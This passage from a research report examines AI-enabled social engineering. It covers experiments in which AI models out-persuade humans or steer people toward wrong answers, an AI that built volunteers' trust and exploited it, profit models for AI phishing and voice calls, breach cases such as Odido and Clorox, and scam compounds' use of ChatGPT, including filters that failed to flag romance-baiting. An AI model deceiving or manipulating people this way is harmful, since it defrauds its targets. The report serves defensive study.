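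The sample is also so small that the gap in installations may be due to chance. Each volunteer had both partners, so the comparison depends on how many people installed only one of the two apps. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then 6 people installed only the AI's, and chance would produce a split that lopsided about 3 times in 100. If nobody installed both, the figure is about 18 in 100. The trust scores are better evidence because they use every volunteer's answers.

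The human partners also had little experience and little motivation. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that compound workers have months of practice and act under threat, so the 18 per cent probably understates what a syndicate can do. The experiment shows that an AI can build a stranger's trust over a week and sometimes exploit it, but it is poor evidence that AI does this better than a professional scammer. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, whereas most real targets ignore the first message.

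Installing an app at a trusted friend's request is a small step, and the volunteers lost nothing by agreeing. It is roughly comparable to the early stage of a scam, when the victim opens an account on the fake platform. Victims hand over their savings later, and the compounds leave that stage to senior specialists.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Persuasion research compares AI with strong human opponents much more often. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people took a quiz and earned money for correct answers. For each question, a chat partner tried to steer the quiz taker to the right answer or, just as often, to the wrong one. The partner was either a person paid for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be an AI and might mislead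 them.

When an AI partner pushed a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent when the partner was a person. Some would have got the question wrong anyway, so the gap of about 10 points is more informative than either figure. The AI's influence faded over repeated questions, but the human partners' influence didn't. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. A fraudster can hide his unreliability for longer, for instance with a trading platform that shows invented profits.

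*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much tougher opponents. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics, prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

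| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of the 275 online workers and debaters did reliably better than the AI. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

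The researchers think the AI is more persuasive because it makes more factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 at human speed. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion between groups. False claims worked about as well as true ones.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The decline would matter to a political campaign but hardly to a fraudster, who needs the target to believe him only until the payment goes through.

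AI persuaders also gained very little from knowing about the person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people. Some of the AI partners were given the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. This personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

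### Is changing an opinion like obtaining access?

Even if AI can out-argue world champions, the persuasion experiments don't directly show that it can talk a help desk into resetting a password, because they measure something different.

Part of the difference is in the task. Someone who has changed her mind about a policy can change it back, and she has broken no rule. The woman on the furniture company's help desk already thinks that locked-out colleagues should get help, so the caller has to convince her that he is a colleague and get her to act on it, rather than change her opinion. None of the persuasion experiments had people decide whether the persuader was who he claimed to be.

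Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also found that opinions and actions respond to different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Phishers ask people to do something similar, though here the organisations were genuine. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

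The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero). Packing the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Changes in opinion came mostly from people who had disagreed with the petition, while extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

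Pretexting is more like collecting signatures from supporters than changing people's minds. The target is usually willing to do what is asked for the right person, and the story persuades her that the right person is asking. So the results for petitions and donations are a better guide to social engineering than the results for opinions, and they aren't reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6 got people to give an extra 21.3 per cent of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 6.6 per cent for professional canvassers from a company that used to raise money for the charity. But the cause was real and the most anyone could lose was £1.

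The eight approaches that the petition team compared also differed little, from 16.2 points added by the weakest to 23.7 by the best, which combined all the others. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to talk at all is the harder problem, since they paid everyone to take part. Attackers have that problem too. Most of the automated calls to Arizona State University staff reached voicemail.

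An AI posing as a person also can't use the speed that gave it an advantage in debates. On the phone, it can only talk as fast as people do. The scammers in Wood and colleagues' recordings spoke between 2 and 3 words a second, and at 2.5 words a second a 294-word reply would take nearly two minutes. In a chat, a page of text that arrives instantly reveals that a machine wrote it, which is why Gressel and colleagues slowed their AI's replies. When limited to human speed, the debating AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so a fraudster would lose little by slowing it down. But its advantage over skilled humans in political arguments probably won't carry over to impersonation.

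Personalisation may matter more in a pretext than in political persuasion. Knowing someone's age and party doesn't make an argument about policy much better, but knowing which supplier a clerk pays, or who her manager is, makes the attacker's story possible. The political result is therefore a poor reason to think personal details are useless to attackers. It doesn't show that they help much either, and in Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis, adapting a message to its recipient raised success by a factor of only 1.5.

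No experiment has yet compared human and AI callers using the same pretext on employees who don't expect it. Heiding and colleagues included human voices for comparison but made no calls, and Figueiredo and colleagues called people but had no human callers. Gressel and colleagues tested both human and AI conversation partners, but on only 22 people. An experiment that did all this would need an employer's agreement and a way to protect staff who give in, as Tu and colleagues' study in Arizona did.

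Such an experiment should also record responses other than yes or no. In a debate, a better argument can still persuade someone who is listening. But an employee who tells the caller to email the company, as many of the secretaries did, has stopped weighing his arguments, so better ones would make no difference.

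## What an attack costs by hand and with AI

If AI is nearly as persuasive as a person and much cheaper to use, attackers can afford to target people they used to ignore.

### Profit per target

On average, an attacker who wants money makes this much from each target:

profit = s × V − c

Here s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is what the attempt costs, including his own time. If a message costs $2 to write and works on one person in ten, he needs more than $20 from each success to make a profit.

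*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, uses this reasoning to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm. An attack has to make money on average across everyone the attacker tries. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

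Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the same idea to targeted attacks in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). A mass attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, while a targeted attack takes effort for each person. If a mass email costs $100 to send to a million people, and one in 10,000 loses $100, the sender makes $9,900. A fraudster who spends an hour on each target reaches 40 people in a 40-hour week. If he deceives one in ten, his success rate is a thousand times higher than the mass mailer's, but he has only four victims and must take $2,475 from each to make as much money.

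The targeted attacker therefore has to find people worth far more than average. Herley argues that this works only if their value is visible from outside and concentrated among a few people, as wealth and fame are. Nearly everyone else is then worth less than the average, so the attacker does best to ignore them. This protected many people who took no precautions.

### Why some scams sound absurd

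Herley's other argument is about people who reply to a scam but never pay. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) treats them as the scammer's false positives. Sending the first email takes little effort, but answering each reply takes work. A far-fetched tale of West African riches puts off almost everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends his time on people who are likely to pay.

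In the invented example below, a scammer emails a million people, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| Repliers who eventually pay | 80 | 50 |
| Profit if each reply takes $20 of work | −$40,000 | $90,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes $1 of work | $150,000 | $99,500 |

The plausible story becomes the better choice once handling a reply costs less than about $6.30. An AI that handles replies for less would remove the reason to tell an absurd story, and people would lose a warning sign. But Herley's argument is a model and doesn't show that scammers choose absurd stories on purpose. Some may copy old letters.

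### What a click costs

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, measured the success and cost of phishing emails. The researchers sent test emails to more than 7,000 staff of a German university during its regular awareness training. For some staff, a program searched the web for the person's email address, and LLMs wrote a profile from the results and composed a personal email. Producing 4,010 of these emails cost about $120, or 3 cents each. The web searches cost $20, and renting a graphics processor for 50 hours cost about $100.

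Of the people sent an AI-written personal email, 10.0 per cent clicked, at a cost of 30 cents per click. A senior researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2 per cent of recipients clicked. To match the AI's cost per click, each handmade email could cost at most about 7 cents, or 62 cents an hour for the writer's time.

But the cheapest click isn't always the most profitable. Suppose a handmade email costs $5, which is seven minutes' pay for someone earning about $43 an hour. It brings in 14.2 more clicks per 100 targets than the AI email and costs $4.97 more, so it pays better per target once a click is worth more than

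$4.97 ÷ 0.142 = $35

This threshold is rough because only 99 people received the handmade emails. The 95 per cent interval for their click rate runs from about 17 to 34 per cent, which puts the threshold between about $21 and $72.

Generic emails, which cost almost nothing, got about 4 per cent of people to click. Comparing all three methods shows whom automation newly exposes.

| Value of a click to the attacker | Best method per target without AI | Best method per target with AI |
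|---|---|---|
| Under $0.51 | Generic | Generic |
| $0.51 to $25 | Generic | Personal, written by AI |
| $25 to $35 | Personal, handmade | Personal, written by AI |
| Over $35 | Personal, handmade | Personal, handmade |

The people in the second row are newly exposed. They were never worth seven minutes of an attacker's time, so they used to get only generic phishing. People in the third row may be slightly safer, because an attacker who switches to AI sends them a less convincing email.

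At the furniture company, suppose a click from any of the 5 people who can approve payments is worth $1,000 to an attacker, and a click from any of the other 195 staff is worth $3. Handmade emails to the 5 bring in an average of $237 each. A handmade email to one of the others would lose $4.27, while an AI email would make 27 cents. The attacker does best by writing to the 5 by hand and using AI for the other 195.

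The 195 AI emails together earn the attacker only about $53. Automation is worthwhile only if he repeats the attack at hundreds of companies, so it matters most for small organisations that no one would have bothered to research by hand.

An attacker also needs information about the target to personalise an email. Czybik and colleagues found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of the 7,741 staff, or 52 per cent. A long online record wasn't necessary, since among the staff who got an AI-written personal email, the third of them with the most public information were the least likely to click.

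### Estimates for email

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model around an experiment with 101 volunteers. About 54 per cent clicked on an email written by human experts, and the same share clicked on one that an AI had researched and written. The volunteers had signed up to receive marketing emails, which may be why they clicked so much more often than the German staff.

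The model multiplies the click rate by the chance that a click leads to money and by an average payoff of $136, an industry estimate. It then subtracts the value of the attacker's time, based on what he could have earned in an ordinary job. The fixed cost is 1 cent for a handmade email and 5 cents for an AI one, of which 4 cents pays for the AI. The table shows the resulting profit per hour.

| Share of clicks that lead to money | Expert, US wage ($34.55) | AI, US wage | Expert, global wage ($2.25) | AI, global wage |
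|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

AI comes out ahead in every row, but how far ahead depends on how the time is counted. The calculation allows 30 minutes for each expert email, although the experts wrote a single text and sent it to all 24 people in their group. Spreading that half hour over all 24 people turns the expert's loss of $31 an hour, at US wages and the middle conversion rate, into a profit of about $48, not far below the AI's $66. The researchers rightly point out that one text wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group, but an attacker could write a new text for each department in much less than half an hour per person.

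They also say that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Such ratios mean little when the profit from handmade emails is close to zero. In the table, the ratio at the global wage is about 82 in the middle row and 36 in the bottom one.

The conversion rates are the weakest part of the model. Researchers have no good measurements of how often a phishing click leads to money, so Heiding and colleagues borrowed figures from online marketing, where the rate is 0.6 per cent for property and 7.9 per cent for food and drink. But someone who clicks on an advertisement and decides not to buy is in a very different position from someone who has been deceived about who is writing to them.

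The researchers estimate that building the tool adds $16,120 to the cost, for 260 hours of work at $62 an hour. The table shows how many people an attacker on the global wage must target to recover this, first at the researchers' own click rate and then at the 10.0 per cent that Czybik and colleagues measured.

| Share of clicks that lead to money | Targets needed at 53.8% clicking | Targets needed at 10.0% clicking |
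|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Never recovers the cost |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | About 69,000 |
| 7.9% | 2,832 | About 16,000 |

The paper says that AI is more cost-effective than human experts for groups of around 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate. Its cost figures don't support this. At the global wage, AI saves about $1.05 per target, so an attacker needs more than 15,000 targets to recover the fixed cost of $16,120.

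### Estimates for phone calls

A phone call occupies a human caller for its whole length, and most calls fail. In their study of AI voices, Heiding and colleagues estimated that an attacker paying callers US wages would lose $27 an hour, while one using the best AI systems would make only $1 to $3 an hour in profit.

Of the six AI systems the researchers tested, attacks in this model make a profit with Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs but lose money with Llama, OpenAI's voice mode and Play.AI. The researchers assume the same development cost of $16,120, which gives the following times to recover it.

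| System | Days of continuous calling to recover $16,120 | Implied profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 226 | $2.97 |
| Gemini | 282 | $2.38 |
| Sesame | 655 | $1.03 |

These times assume one call after another, day and night. An attacker can't usefully phone people at night, but he can run many calls at once, which a human caller can't. With 20 lines open for eight hours a day, he would recover the cost with ElevenLabs in about 34 days. He is limited by how many people he can find who answer.

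Comparing AI with callers on American wages also favors AI, because few criminals need to hire American callers. Fred Heiding, who led the study, wrote in an online discussion that a worker in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expected this to change in the coming years. If the voice study used the same US wage as the email study, its human callers bring in about $7.50 an hour before wages, so a caller paid $2 an hour would earn the employer about $5.50, almost twice as much as the best AI.

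### Forced labour and falling prices

Gressel and colleagues report that scam-compound insiders interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 also named cost as the main barrier to fully automating romance-baiting, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI services. The researchers expect falling AI prices to remove this barrier.

The effect of cheaper AI depends on the kind of attack. For email it is very small, because the AI already costs little compared with what each email earns. In the researchers' email model, with a 10.0 per cent click rate and the middle conversion rate, making the AI ten times cheaper would raise the profit per target only from about 23 cents to 27 cents. The main effect would be on low-value attacks, because personalising an email would become worthwhile for clicks worth 5 cents instead of 51.

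Lower running costs could make AI callers more profitable than human ones. If an AI caller brings in the same $7.50 an hour as a human, the best system in the voice study must cost about $4.50 an hour to run. If that cost fell by a little more than half, the system would be more profitable than a human caller paid $2 an hour. If it fell tenfold, the system would make a profit of about $7 an hour, and a human caller could match that only by working for almost nothing.

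A day of text conversation uses far more computing than one email. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, the AI had to process its invented life story, summaries of earlier days and recent messages again for every reply. Suppose a compound spends $10 a day on each worker, and each worker keeps 30 conversations going. That is 33 cents a day per conversation. If an AI sends 50 replies a day in each conversation at 1.5 cents a reply, it costs 75 cents. Labour is again cheaper, but only until the price of AI falls by slightly more than half.

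Making conversations cheaper would put different people at risk than making emails cheaper. Scam compounds now drop unpromising targets early to save their workers' time. If each additional conversation cost almost nothing, scammers would have little reason to give up on anyone who was still answering.

Gressel and colleagues think pressure from law enforcement may push syndicates towards software even before it is cheaper. A compound needs buildings, guards and protection from local officials, and police can raid it. But an AI would still need the bought identities that workers often use to set up profiles, which cost $70 to $100 each.

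### What the models leave out

*Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that many technically possible attacks aren't worth carrying out once you count the cost of finding targets and turning access into money. Heiding and colleagues' email model leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes their profit estimates too high.

Leaving out the costs of follow-up work and money laundering could make the model's profit estimates much too high. With a 10.0 per cent click rate and the middle conversion rate, an attacker has to email about 426 people to get one payoff of $136. The emails cost $37, which leaves a profit of $99 in the model. But about 43 people click, and only one of them brings in money. If each click takes ten minutes to follow up at the global wage, that costs another $16. If the people who launder the money keep half of it, the attacker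 loses a further $68. That leaves $15, so he would have to target more than 460,000 people, rather than 69,000, to cover the cost of the tool.

AI could also do some of the follow-up work, so this cost may fall. Laundering is harder to automate because it depends on bank accounts and people willing to move stolen money. Insiders from the scam compounds also thought the final stage of a scam was too important to hand to software.

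The models also leave out contact between targets. In a real organisation, one person who reports a message can protect the rest. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, 5 handmade emails have a 10 per cent chance of prompting at least one report, while 100 AI emails have an 87 per cent chance. Sending more messages costs little, but it shortens each campaign because someone is likely to report it sooner.

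In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the university also set its spam filter to let the emails through, an advantage a criminal wouldn't have, so the 3-cent figure doesn't account for messages that never arrive. This may not matter much, since when the researchers tested the filter on 3,949 of the emails, it flagged only one. But the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rate.

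The risk of punishment adds little to a scammer's costs. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05 per cent of perpetrators are ever caught. Even if a scammer valued staying out of prison at $1 million, a risk that small would add at most $500 to his expected costs over his career.

If cheap AI leads many more attackers to send personalized emails, recipients will probably become warier and each attacker will get fewer clicks. Heiding and colleagues say that, for this reason, the large profits in their model may be short-lived.

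Some attackers don't want money. In 2016, a spear-phishing email gave hackers access to the account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. For attackers like these, a single target can justify weeks of work by hand, so saving a few dollars on the email doesn't matter.

AI lowers costs for defenders as well, but they have to check every email. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with an AI model costs between $3.36 and $8.94. About 1 per cent of emails are phishing, so screening costs the defender 34 to 89 cents per phishing email, while the attacker pays about 5 cents to send one. Screening can still be worthwhile, because each successful attack costs the victim far more. All three models they priced would save more than they cost if 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to a loss, but only the cheapest would if the rate is 0.6 per cent.

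## Real attacks: case reports, incident counts and criminals' use of AI

Cost models predict what a sensible attacker would do, while police statements, court papers and crime statistics record some of what attackers have done. But many of these accounts come from people with money or a reputation at stake.

### The calls to Odido

In early February 2026, someone phoned customer service at Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, and claimed to work in its IT department. The call raised suspicion, and the company warned employees about a possible scam. A day later, on 6 February, another call succeeded. The police gave this account, which the Dutch news outlet Hart van Nederland reported in *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026).

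In September the police made the caller's voice public, hoping someone would recognise it. According to the police account in Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026), he told the employee that she needed to log in to an internal system to fix a problem. He used so much of the company's terminology that she took him for a colleague. He directed her to a copy of the login page, where she entered her username and password, and she then passed on the verification code. At the end of the call he told her she had nothing to worry about.

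The intruders took data on about 6.2 million people, according to NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026). A hacking group called ShinyHunters claimed the attack. The ransom demand was €1 million, according to Darroch's *Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack* (2026). Odido refused to pay, and the group published the data, which included bank account and passport numbers, according to *Odido Data Breach*, an entry on the leak-tracking website Have I Been Pwned.

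The caller posed as the person giving help, rather than the person asking for it as in the furniture company's case. The employee only had to log in, as she presumably did every working day. In the coexisting-choice-criteria model, a request like this is likely to trigger routine choice.

The main cue was vocabulary, as in Mitnick's calls. The reports don't explain how the Odido caller learned the company's terms. He may have picked some up during the first, failed call.

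As at the furniture company, the missing check was a call back, in this case to the IT department on a number she already had. The verification code was no substitute for that call, because it helps confirm that the right person is logging in but not that she is on the right page.

Odido also had no limit on how much customer data each employee could see. *Inside The Odido Breach*, a commentary by the analyst firm Forrester, points out that one customer service account could see the data of millions of customers, and that Odido had kept data it had promised to delete. Deceiving one employee would have done far less damage if her account had shown only the customers she was dealing with. Three Dutch regulators are investigating, according to one of them, the consumer and markets authority ACM.

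The warning's failure is less surprising than it looks, because an attacker needs to deceive only one person. Suppose the warning cut each employee's chance of being deceived from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. A caller who tried seven employees would still have a 52 per cent chance of deceiving at least one.

Early reports differed from the police account. Total Telecom's *Hackers pose as IT department to break into Odido's systems* cited anonymous sources who told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that employees had fallen for phishing emails before the callers persuaded them to approve a login. The two accounts may describe parts of the same attack, but a researcher would have classified it as email phishing from the early reports and voice phishing from the police account.

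### Password resets at Clorox and MGM Resorts

In August 2023, someone phoned the help desk that the IT services company Cognizant ran for Clorox, the American bleach maker. Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant, filed in California in July 2025, describes the calls and quotes from transcripts. The caller posed as a Clorox employee and said he couldn't connect because he had no password, and the agent gave him one. He also got the agent to reset the employee's multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that a login requires. He then did the same with the account of an IT security worker.

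This is almost exactly the furniture company's case. Clorox says agents had to verify a caller before any reset, for example by asking for his username and his manager's name, but that they asked this caller for nothing. Those questions would have stopped an unprepared caller, but an outsider can often find out who manages whom, so they might not have stopped someone who had done some research.

Clorox puts the damage at about $380 million and wants Cognizant to pay. Cognizant blamed Clorox's own security and replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks. The transcripts are unusually good evidence of what people said, but Clorox chose the excerpts and had a reason to present the attack as crude, because a simpler trick makes Cognizant look worse.

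The MGM Resorts case is better known, but the evidence about it is much thinner. In September 2023 an attack disrupted slot machines, room keys and bookings at the company's casinos and hotels, and MGM told investors that it had cost about $100 million in earnings. The popular account is that the attackers found an employee on LinkedIn, phoned the help desk and got in after a ten-minute conversation. That account comes from a post on X by vx-underground, an online archive of malicious software, which attributed the attack to the ransomware group ALPHV. A few days later ALPHV said in a statement that it had not claimed the attack before.

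A call to the help desk is still the most likely explanation for the MGM breach. Less than two weeks earlier, Okta, which supplied MGM's login software, had warned that callers were persuading the help desks of several American customers to reset multi-factor authentication for staff with powerful accounts. But the claim that the call took ten minutes, which security trainers often quote, comes from one second-hand post.

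### The video meeting at Arup

In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing until a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to take part. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

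Hong Kong police said the others on the call were fakes that the fraudsters had prepared in advance from public recordings. The fake colleagues therefore barely spoke with the employee. They provided authority and social proof, because several familiar people seemed to treat the transaction as normal.

Unlike the employee at Odido, this one looked for confirmation, but the attackers supplied it. A call with several people the employee knew would have been excellent evidence a few years earlier, when hardly anyone could have faked it. Testing a fraudulent trading platform with a small withdrawal is the same mistake, because it also relies on evidence the attackers control. The fraud ended when the employee contacted head office, and doing so before paying would have prevented it.

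Of these cases, Arup also comes closest to showing that AI made the difference, because the employee was suspicious of the message until the video removed the doubt. This depends on the account of the employee, who had just paid out $25 million and had good reason to stress how convincing the fakes were.

### Why these cases became public

These four cases show how an attack can succeed, but they are too poor a sample to show how often attacks do. The public heard about Odido because it had to tell millions of customers, about MGM because its casinos stopped working, about Clorox largely because it sued its supplier, and about Arup because the police described the fraud. A company that loses a modest sum or stops the caller seldom announces it. Even Odido's first call became public only because the second one worked.

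### How often deception starts a breach

The broadest count comes from the American telecoms company Verizon, which collects incident records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, insurers and its own investigators. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest edition of its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, draws on more than 31,000 security incidents that took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so Odido isn't among them. Over 22,000 of these were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. A forged invoice that a clerk pays may therefore not count as a breach.

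Social engineering was the third most common pattern, with 3,814 breaches, or about one in six. Verizon also found that attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 per cent of breaches, by phishing in 16 per cent, by misusing stolen passwords in 13 per cent and by pretexting in 6 per cent.

Verizon uses "pretexting" more narrowly than usual, for attacks in which someone interacts with the target, as on a phone call. It uses "phishing" for messages sent in the hope of a click. A fake parcel-delivery email therefore counts as phishing, not pretexting, even though it uses a pretext.

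In total, 22 per cent of breaches began with phishing or pretexting. The true share is probably higher, because Verizon often can't tell how attackers got the passwords they used, and phishing is one source. If every breach that began with a stolen password had started with phishing, the share would be 35 per cent. Discussions of social engineering often cite a larger figure, the 62 per cent of breaches that involve a "human element". That figure also includes stolen passwords and employees' mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often attackers deceive people.

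Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* ranks the causes differently, with social engineering as the most common way in. It draws on more than 700 cases that the security company's investigators handled. Phishing accounted for 65 per cent of the social engineering cases, and 23 per cent involved a voice call or a message asking the target to call back. Both counts can be right, because companies hire outside investigators mostly after serious intrusions, while Verizon also receives records from the police and insurers. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, but that would give it as much reason to stress software flaws as social engineering.

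Verizon's investigators also describe a common sequence in which attackers create a problem and then offer to solve it. They sign an employee up to so many mailing lists that spam floods her inbox. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then contacts her through Microsoft Teams and offers to fix it by taking control of her computer. This guarantees premise alignment because the attackers' story about her inbox is true, whereas an ordinary phisher who sends a fake parcel notice has to reach someone who happens to be expecting a parcel.

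Rapport matters more in spying than in these quick intrusions. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involved social engineering, often through long contact with the target. Some attackers pose as recruiters and offer the employee a job.

### Telephone tests and email tests

In the 2026 report, the median click rate across 8,395 simulated email campaigns was 1.4 per cent. For simulated attacks by phone, which include text messages as well as calls, the median was close to 2 per cent. Verizon describes this as a 40 per cent increase.

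The phone figure rests on only 35 campaigns, as Verizon points out. If those were a random sample, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere between the success rates of the 12th- and 24th-ranked campaigns. They probably aren't random, because few companies run such tests, and those that do may already have a problem with scam calls. Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations, announced in a press release that it had supplied some of the data (Help Net Security, *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

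Combining calls with text messages hides how live calls compare with written messages, which is the comparison that matters most for pretexting. A live caller can answer questions and press for a decision, while a text message is much like an email. The Twente callers' success rate was far above either of Verizon's medians, though it counts only people who answered.

### Losses reported to the FBI

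The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints that victims file online. In 2025 it received just over a million, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The figures in the table come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), except the average, which is calculated from them.

| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
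|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Impersonation of government | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
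| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

Phishing is the most frequent complaint and one of the least costly to victims. Many people who report a phishing message have presumably lost nothing, and when a message leads to a more serious crime, the loss may be counted under another category, such as business email compromise. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much harm phishing does.

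Romance-baiting is hard to find in the table for a similar reason. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the investment losses to cryptocurrency schemes, largely run by scam compounds. The romance category therefore leaves out most of the money that scammers take by posing as friends.

The FBI's figures depend on whether victims complain and what they say about their losses, so people too ashamed to complain are left out. The figures for business losses are especially incomplete. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, but this total normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs. MGM estimated its losses from one attack in 2023 at about three times that total.

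The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, separately counted $7.9 billion in investment scam losses in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Someone may report the same fraud to both agencies, so the two totals can't be added.

### What criminals use AI for

The most direct evidence comes from the scam compounds. In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in their interviews with insiders. All 34 people interviewed from then on said that AI was part of their daily work, and all named ChatGPT. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared the Chinese government was watching.

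Workers mostly used the software to help them write. They pasted in a rough draft and asked for a different tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. They translated messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and gave the model a target's earlier messages so that it could draft a reply. At least three-quarters of these interviews also described brief video calls with a swapped face, meant to prove that the persona was real.

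Automation was rarer. In fewer than 35 per cent of the interviews, people described pilot projects in which software wrote varied opening messages or helped one worker answer several targets at once. Nobody described an AI running the whole trust-building stage alone.

The researchers found the 34 insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and some of the 34 may have worked in the same compounds, so they weren't a random sample of scam workers. If they had been, the result would imply that at least about 92 per cent of scam workers used AI. It is reasonable to conclude that AI was in common use in these operations by 2025. The interviews can't show whether it brought in more money, because nobody compared teams that used it with teams that didn't.

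In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 users a month that offered several AI models to people running romance scams. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scammers in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria had used ChatGPT. It said that criminals "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", and estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to carry them out.

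Unlike outside researchers, these companies can inspect what criminals typed. But they have an interest in showing that they catch abuse and that their products do more good than harm, and they can count only the abuse they recognise. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular content filters, including OpenAI's, and the filters flagged none, apparently because friendly conversation looks harmless. OpenAI's investigators have other ways of finding scammers, but the company's estimate may still leave out many who seem to be chatting with a friend.

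The FBI published figures on AI for the first time in its 2025 report. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2 per cent of all complaints. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which adds that the FBI thinks the true totals could be higher.

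The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average. Investment scams account for about 70 per cent of the AI losses and are the most expensive common type with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. AARP reports that older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million in AI losses, or 39 per cent. People over 60 bore 37 per cent of the losses in all complaints, so the figures don't suggest that AI fraud falls especially hard on older people.

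Whether a complaint mentions AI depends on what the victim noticed. Someone deceived by a well-written message cannot know whether software wrote it. People who suspect a synthetic voice may also be wrong. In Heiding and colleagues' listening test, people labelled human callers as AI more often than not. If employees made this mistake as often, they would attribute more than half of their company's fraudulent calls to AI even if every caller was human.

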